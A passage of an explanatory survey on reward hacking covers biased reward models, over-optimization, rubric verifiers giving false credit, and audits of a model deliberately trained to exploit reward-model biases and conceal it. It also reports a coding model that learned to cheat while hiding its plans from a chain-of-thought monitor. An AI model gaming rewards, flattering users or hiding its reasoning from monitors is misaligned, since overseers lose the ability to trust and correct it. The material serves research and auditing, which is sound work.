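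The human votes are essential because some features deserve some reward. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked it too, so the models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The average disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version loses reduced this modestly, to 32.5%.

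Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *One Bias After Another*, using questions with known answers. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added the user's own suggestion to the question. The table shows how often each model sided with the user. The ideal is 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
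|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The same reward models penalized expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure". On school mathematics problems, the older model rewarded padding, but several newer ones penalized it, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected. Anyone choosing a reward model therefore has to measure the direction of a bias as well as its size.

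Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. This didn't work for sycophancy, because any change that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. All five reward models are public and of modest size, so the exact rates may not hold for leading companies' private ones.

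Auditors can use real comparisons instead of rewritten ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembles 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, so an auditor also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer one.

### How far a policy can climb

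A biased reward model can still improve a policy up to a point, and Gao and colleagues measured where that point lies. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized a policy against each smaller model. They then checked the resulting answers with the gold model.

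They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original policy's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

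Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The next table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
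| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy's score keeps rising past both peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

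Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and in these answers features such as length no longer indicate quality. Ordinary random noise in the scores would not explain the decline, because it would only shrink the gain, as in the bell-curve example.

The experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition, so its curves cannot show what happens when raters themselves pick an answer that only looks right. The peak could come earlier if answers were scored by what people really want.

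### What later experiments added

Over-optimization also occurs when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

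Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √(ln M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

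They also prove a limit in a simplified setting where true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s:

gain ≤ s √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit. So collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies increasing K by only about ln 10, or 2.3.

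The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The square-root version explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation, but plain ln M fit almost as well, and slightly better in two runs with noisy labels. The gold standard was again a reward model, so this experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes.

### When removing one bias feeds another

A natural fix for a reward model that favors long answers is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training a small Llama model. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A likely reason is that hedging takes words and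 reward models tend to give confident answers high scores, so the Llama model could shorten its answers by leaving out hedges.

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this problem. They construct four cases that share a reward model, a correction and results on a fixed set of test answers, and differ only in the starting policy. After training, one case is a clean success, one improves but picks up a new bias, one replaces the old bias with a new one without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. No score computed on the fixed answers can distinguish the four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

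The auditor instead has to examine the policy's outputs after optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward model with best-of-n or a short training run, on at least two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another. Their own procedure can rule out only new biases that the auditor thought to measure.

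### Second opinions and ensembles

A stronger judge is not necessarily an independent check on a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three large language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer judges may do better, but an auditor should run the one-feature pairs on the judge too. An answer key is more independent, and a trivia quiz with known answers revealed the drawback of the length penalty.

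Another approach is to train several reward models, an *ensemble*, and treat an answer as suspect when their scores differ. A cautious developer might reward the policy with the lowest of the scores. This helps with errors that vary from model to model. But suppose model k gives an answer the score

r_k = true quality + shared error + own error_k

The first two terms are the same for every model, so the spread between scores depends only on the third. Five reward models might score the correct answer about the grant between 0.9 and 1.1, and the flattering wrong one between 1.5 and 1.7. The scores for each answer differ little, but even the lowest score for the wrong answer is above the highest score for the correct one.

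Reward models in an ensemble share errors when they learn from the same comparisons. If raters picked the list 65.5% of the time, training on their choices pushes every model toward rewarding lists, whatever its random starting values. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the subtitle of their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Using different raters and base models should make an ensemble more informative, but all five models that Fein and colleagues tested, from three developers, often sided with users who were wrong. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good, though disagreement is still a good reason to have a person check it.

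### Auditing a model that exploits reward models

The policies described so far drifted toward whatever earned reward, but in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model with a more general aim. They trained it on invented documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

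The model also exploited biases that it had only read about and that training had never rewarded. It had therefore learned a general tendency to do whatever its training suggested reward models score highly. An auditor who checked only for the rewarded biases, and saw them disappear after a correction, could easily miss this tendency.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them worked it out. Their successful methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into recognizable features. They also used unusual prompts, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective was less effective. The fourth team failed. It could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Four teams are too few for firm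 conclusions, but most buyers of AI systems have the same access as the fourth team.

AI agents can now repeat such audits many times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had implanted in test models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in *AuditBench*, using 56 models with hidden behaviors, including deference to users who are wrong. Their agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58.0% with the most effective tool tested, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

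That trial also suggests that the 2025 audit was relatively easy. Models that learned their behavior from invented documents, as Marks and colleagues' model partly did, were the easiest to expose. Among models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, so a stronger agent might do better.

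### Train on the measure or hold it back?

Once developers have a measure that detects bad behavior, they can train the model to score well on it or use it only as a test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the arguments on both sides. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before answering.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI researchers later observed something similar. They penalized a coding model when a monitor detected plans to cheat in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing its plans there.

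Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, argues that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior. Developers already train on whether an answer looks good to a judge, and Nanda sees no principled reason to allow that but forbid training on measures of a model's internals. John Wentworth accepts the comparison but objects to both kinds of training. He objects to RLHF because it rewards bad behavior that looks good.

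A numerical example helps locate the disagreement. Suppose half of all training runs produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of the well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If the developer keeps the test out of training, a model that passes has a 90% chance of being well behaved, and getting a pass takes two runs on average. If the developer trains on the test until every model passes, passing no longer helps identify the well-behaved models, so the chance that a model is well behaved is just the share of runs that produce one. If training on the test raises that share from 50% to 80%, the developer saves one run on average but gets a less trustworthy model. If it raises the share to 95%, training on the test is the better choice.

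Neither policy is always right, because the better choice depends on how much of the training pressure improves behavior and how much only hides the problem. But a developer can't tell 80% from 95% using the test it trained on. It needs a measure that wasn't used in training, which is a strong argument for holding one back even if Nanda is right. The post similarly favors training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation.

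A reserved measure can also become less reliable without being part of the reward. A developer who saves 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the best reserved score has applied best-of-100 selection to that measure. A measure that closely resembles one used in training may be unreliable from the start. An auditor should therefore ask which measures the developer trained on, how similar the reserved ones are, and how many times the developer has used them to choose between models.

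## Rubrics used as training rewards

A reward model fitted to comparisons gives each answer a single number, with no reasons for a developer to check. A *rubric* is easier to inspect because it lists weighted requirements for one question. A second model, the *verifier*, judges whether an answer meets each requirement, and the weighted result becomes the reward.

### From a checklist to a number

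Let w_k be the weight of item k, which is negative if the item describes something undesirable. The verifier sets g_k = 1 if the item is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

R = [ Σ_(w_k>0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k<0) |w_k| (1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|

An answer therefore earns points for containing what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't, and R always lies between 0 and 1.

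Suppose someone who earns €23,000 asks a chatbot about the city's heating grant. The chatbot states the income limit, suggests calling the grant office, and invents a deadline of 1 March.

| Item | Weight | True of the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the €20,000 limit | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains how to ask for an exception | 3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests contacting the grant office | 2 | Yes | 2 |
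| Makes a false claim about the grant | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The reward is 7/14 = 0.50. Without the invented deadline it would be 11/14 = 0.79.

This reward can go wrong through verifier error or an incomplete rubric. The verifier would make an error if it counted "call the office" as an explanation of how to ask for an exception, which would raise the reward to 10/14 = 0.71. The rubric is incomplete because no item mentions padding, so the chatbot could add two pages of general advice on saving energy without changing the reward, even if the verifier made no mistakes.

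Developers usually train on rubrics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question (16 in the main experiments below), and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Rubric rewards spread in 2025 because reinforcement learning had worked very well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, and developers wanted similar gains in areas like medicine that lack such checks. Papers that year such as *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* broke the quality of an answer into items that a language model could check separately, and HealthBench supplied physician-written rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations. Rubrics also let developers read and edit the criteria they are rewarding.

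### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three larger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while the strong verifier agreed with it on 92% of both.

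The researchers then measured an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they took the items the verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

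A larger policy did not help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't collecting more false credit. If each checkpoint brought 64 false credits, the rate would be 39% with 100 genuine credits and 65% with only 34, because genuine improvements had become rarer. But the answers also got worse. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the verifier's own reward kept rising. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but these scores imply about 20%.) With the strong verifier, the score ended at 0.316.

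Scores from the training verifier and a stronger judge also diverged in other experiments. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test answers rose to 72%.

### Three kinds of false credit

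Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause, and found three kinds in similar proportions:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** An item has several parts and the answer meets only some of them, for example by recommending a treatment without the required explanation of its risks.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The verifier credits something that the answer never states, because it seems to follow from the rest.
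- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic but not the required claim. An item might require the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the verifier accepts "blood volume changes".

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. In nearly a third of all cases, a rubric item joined two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such items before training should help, though the study didn't test this.

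*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows false credit more directly. In one example, a patient with a stent asks a chatbot how often to come in for checkups and whether the answer depends on the region. One rubric item requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the item as met.

Fan and Yoon tested how common this was by taking 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and having GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the relevant rubric item. Of the two verifiers tested, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic sentences, they still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. So the required content affected the verdict, but much less than it should have. The result depends partly on how cleanly GPT-5.5 made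 the deletions, which a developer repeating the test can check by reading a sample.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier fixes only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong verifier to those of the original, untrained model on 500 questions. The same three panel models judged each pair of answers, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

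The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Things to include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, made up 90.2% of their total weight, while avoiding errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fit neither group. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for things to avoid. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. One would expect these changes from the theorem about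 omitted qualities, since the rubrics don't penalize padding, which may satisfy another item.

The share of the model's claims that were false probably didn't rise. For a given question, answers that met more of the rubric's criteria for what to include made more claims and more false claims, but the share that were false barely changed. The judges' correctness scale counts errors, so a longer answer loses marks even if its error rate stays the same. This is a sensible way to grade medical advice, because a patient can act on any false claim.

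The judges worked without the rubric, but they also weren't entirely neutral. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Some of the 78.4% must be due to those instructions. A reader who wanted exhaustive coverage and planned to check every claim might prefer the trained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation a correlation because they did not train on rubrics with a different balance. They found a smaller decline of 0.24 points in overall quality on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. But they were testing the same trained model on different questions, so the result can't show that training on more balanced rubrics would have prevented the damage.

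### A warning signal from the policy itself

Running three large judges throughout training takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how closely the policy's ordinary behavior resembles its behavior when it can see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the developer shows the policy 300 questions together with their rubrics and collects ten answers to each. The policy then calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric in view and with the question alone. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

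Δ = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, Δ is −0.3. If training raises the first average to −1.0 and leaves the second unchanged, Δ rises to −0.1. A value nearer zero means that the policy now writes much the same without the rubric as with it. Training should stop when Δ levels off or starts to fall.

This works because the policy can already use a rubric it is shown. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when the model had the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above about 0.38. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it was not useful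 for deciding when to stop.

The gap can't detect what the rubric omits, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving through the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. A developer who relied on the gap alone would have continued training. Calculating the gap also requires the model's token probabilities, which someone using the model through a chat window usually doesn't have.

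### How good are the reference judges?

The study's main limitation is that its reference judges are also language models, which may make the same mistakes as the verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against medical and science experts on about 3,200 graded items in each field. On a 100-point agreement measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. The strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of its 15% to 21% exploitation rate may therefore be disagreement between equally good judges.

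The weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5, only a few points lower. This modest gap on ordinary answers apparently became large once training began to favor answers that the verifier misjudged. But the experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so their labels don't show how reliable the panel is on answers from an optimized policy. Each configuration was also trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

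Model judges can do much worse on harder tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the top models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

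With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The human standard is also unreliable, since agreement among the researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It reached 77% after they had done so and Baig and colleagues had kept only confident preferences with a large difference in scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had little room to reason and no web search. More effort might raise both the researchers' agreement and the models' scores.

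TASTE shows that a model that excels at other work may still be a poor judge, so a developer has to check a judge on the task it will be grading. This doesn't undermine the panel's verdicts, because judging a medical answer is probably easier than predicting which research will pay off.

### Remedies for verifier error

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger verifier. In medicine, this kept the exploitation rate at or below 21% and cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. In science, it cut the decline from 1.65 points to 0.31. A stronger verifier costs more, however, and quality still declined in both fields.

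Under MetaRubric, the verifier instead gives each item three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The item earns the lowest of the three. In the stent example, the chatbot never asks for the patient's location, so a correct content score of 0 would leave the item with no credit for the general remark. The verifier could get that score wrong too, so on most of the tasks a separate small model also has to answer factual questions using only the policy's response.

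MetaRubric also revises the rubric between stages of training. It gives more weight to the kinds of items that the policy keeps failing and rewrites vague wording, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite must preserve the original requirement and improve agreement with reference judges on held-out answers. These conditions keep the rubric from drifting toward what the policy already does, but they also prevent a rewrite from adding a requirement that the rubric's author forgot. MetaRubric does reduce the reward for irrelevant, incoherent or wordy answers, which covers a few things that rubrics commonly omit.

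*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each training step, without changing the verifier or the items' wording. It ignores the same items for every answer to a question so that the scores remain comparable. A model might satisfy "well organized" on every question by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, but this trick earns no credit at steps where that item is ignored.

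On average, dropout only shrinks an answer's lead over its group, and GRPO's rescaling removes that effect, leaving only the noise dropout adds. Suppose two answers each lead their group by about 6 points, one because of a single 6-point item and the other because of six 1-point items. If each item has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 3 points, but the variance is 0.25 × 36 = 9 for the first answer and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for the second. Training therefore gets a less steady signal from an answer that depends on one item. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

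Duplicate items weaken the method. If three items state the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar items and drops them together, which removes the requirement half the time.

### Remedies for omissions

The direct remedy is to add items that penalize what an answer should avoid, which Mahmoud and colleagues list as an untested next step. The effect depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that adding a sentence to an answer has a 50% chance of earning a 3-point item and a 20% chance of introducing the answer's first false claim. If the penalty for a false claim is 4 points, the sentence gains 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 points on average, so training will favor it. If the penalty is 8 points, the sentence loses 0.1 points on average. If the rubric has only one yes-or-no item for false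 claims, those after the first carry no further penalty. Penalizing each one would avoid that, if the verifier can recognize them.

Nobody can list every way an answer might go wrong, and a policy may develop new faults during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by comparing pairs of answers as training proceeds and using the differences to update the rubric. Unlike MetaRubric's rewrites, these updates can add requirements that the original rubric lacked. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest this approach, again without testing it.

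*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding and fixing omissions in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that satisfies every rubric item but has a serious defect, a second confirms that the defect is real, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In the paper's simplest example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

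It is important that the attacking model writes the bad answer. When it only described possible defects, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 71.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the full method and 70.1% for rubrics without any repair. The process still depends on a model to recognize defects, so it is likely to miss those the model can't recognize.

### What the measured gains mean

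| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger verifier | Verifier error | Medical exploitation rate of 15–21%, against a rise to 65% |
| MetaRubric | Verifier error, vague items | 6.0 to 20.4 points more accuracy on PubMedQA (questions about medical research) than ordinary GRPO |
| Rubric Dropout | Verifier error | Stronger judge's score late in training up to 3 points higher in medicine and 7 in science |
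| Items for what to avoid | Omissions | Not tested by Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Online elicitation | Omissions | Not tested by Mahmoud and colleagues |
| RubricArmor | Omissions, vague items | 3.1 points better than the next-best method at picking the better answer; best in 13 of 15 comparisons after training |

The experiments used different models and tests, so the sizes of these effects can't be used to rank the remedies. MetaRubric's advantage on PubMedQA shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.8 points against the best alternative training algorithm. A model retrained from the start on MetaRubric's final rubric scored 9.04 on the hardest HealthBench questions, below both ordinary GRPO (10.56) and the full method (13.02). The benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting the rubric as the policy changes.

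Rubric Dropout mostly slows the decline. In the largest science experiment, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the rubric items dropped. The peaks were close, at 67.5% and 69.8%, so a developer who can stop training near the peak has less to gain from dropout. Dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none. The stronger judge also graded against a rubric, so these results provide little evidence about omissions.

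RubricArmor has the best evidence of any remedy for omissions, but that evidence is indirect. Its trained models also did better in comparisons that correct for length and style, which suggests they weren't winning by padding their answers. A more direct test would follow the models through long training and compare them with the original models without using a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

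### What to check, and in what order

1. **Read the rubric before training.** Add up the weight on things to avoid and split any item that joins two requirements. Then write some bad answers that satisfy every item, or have a model write them, and repair the rubric wherever one gets full marks.
2. **Test the verifier on the policy's own answers.** Have experts grade a few hundred items, and count false credits separately from missed ones, because false credits are what training will exploit. Delete the required content from some credited answers and grade them again. If many keep their credit, use a stronger verifier or add a separate check that the content is present.
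3. **Watch more than the reward during training.** Save regular checkpoints, and plot the self-internalization gap and the average answer length beside the reward. If the gap stops improving while the reward rises, pause the run.
4. **Have a stronger judge apply the same rubric.** Use a model from a different company, and compare the checkpoint where the gap peaked with the latest one. If this judge rejects much of the newly credited material, the verifier is at fault, and adding items to the rubric won't fix it.
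5. **Compare the trained model with the original without the rubric.** Do this even if the stronger judge agrees with the verifier. Use people who know the subject for at least a sample, hide which model wrote which answer, and keep their verdicts out of the reward. If they prefer the original after the fourth check has found little verifier error, the rubric is probably missing something, and the answers that lost are the place to look for it.

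## Systems that treat the proxy as evidence about the criterion

Repairing a rubric gives a policy a better target, but the policy still learns to maximize whatever the rubric rewards. Another approach changes how the system uses its proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a written reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants, and that a system should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

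"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, then sends it somewhere with lava, which she never thought to penalize. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through the lava. But a reward that did penalize lava would have produced the same behavior on Alice's maps, so her choice of reward isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

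### Inferring what the proxy was for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it produces good behavior, judged by the true criterion, in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights in the reward that the designer wrote, w* the weights in the true reward, and M̃ the training environment. A course of action ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and its true value is w*·φ(ξ). The assumption then becomes

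P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average of the features that result from following w̃ in M̃. The number β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, and at high values almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible criterion:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the *prior*, the probability the system gave that criterion before seeing the proxy. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Without this term, a criterion that rates all behavior highly would look likely whichever proxy the designer wrote.

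In the heating grant example, suppose a system assigns equal probability to two possible aims, that the city wants to support people on low incomes (A) or that it wants to support people who cannot afford to heat their homes (B). The city could have set an income limit or required a home inspection that measures need perfectly. Each rule's value is the share of households it decides correctly, and β is 10.

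| | Rule designed for the town | Rule designed for the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the income limit if the city wants A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of the income limit if the city wants B | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Chance of writing the income limit if A | 52.5% | 95.3% |
| Chance of writing the income limit if B | 47.5% | 4.7% |
| Probability of A, given the income limit | 52.5% | 95.3% |

The inspection's values are reversed, with 0.99 in the town and 0.70 in the hills under A, and 1.00 in both under B. The first percentage is therefore e^10/(e^10 + e^9.9) = 52.5%. An income limit written for the town is almost no evidence of what the city wants, because both aims lead to much the same decisions there. The same limit written for the hills is strong evidence for A, because a city that cared about heating would have seen it fail there.

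That second inference could easily be wrong. A city that wanted B might have used an income limit in the hills because it couldn't pay for inspections, and the formula would treat the effect of its tight budget as a preference. Someone who knew about the budget could include the cost of inspections in the values, but the system can't learn from the formula that this cost matters.

### Planning for the worst case

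The retired teacher on €23,000 in the stone house should get the grant under B but not under A. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and asking the city what it wants carries a penalty of 0.1. If the rule was designed for the town, the average penalty is 0.525 for paying the grant and 0.475 for refusing it, so the system should ask. If the rule was designed for the hills, the average penalty for refusing is only 0.047, which is lower than the penalty for asking, so a system that minimizes the average penalty will refuse without asking.

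Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious planner. It draws a sample of possible rewards from the probabilities above and picks the plan with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ)

Paying and refusing each have a worst case of 1, and asking has a worst case of 0.1. This planner therefore asks under either rule, as long as its sample includes both A and B. Averaging would be a poor choice for a robot that can't ask questions, because planning for the average over many rewards is the same as planning for their mean as a single fixed reward.

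Rewards have no natural zero, so the planner also has to measure each plan against a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results from the average behavior in the training environment. In effect, their robot sticks to what was normal in training when it is unsure.

They tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They measured how often the robot entered the lava in four versions of the task:

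- The robot could detect lava, but training had given no information about how to weigh it.
- Two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target.
- The robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, with no lava signal among them, and Alice's reward was a formula fitted to those numbers.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

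In the first three cases, the method was good at keeping the robot out of lava that a robot that took the proxy literally would enter. In the second, the robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. The fourth case was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target before any inference about Alice's wishes began. An agency creates the same difficulty if it reduces an applicant's file to "eligible" or "ineligible" before the system receives it.

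Caution has a cost too. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold.

### More rules and better questions

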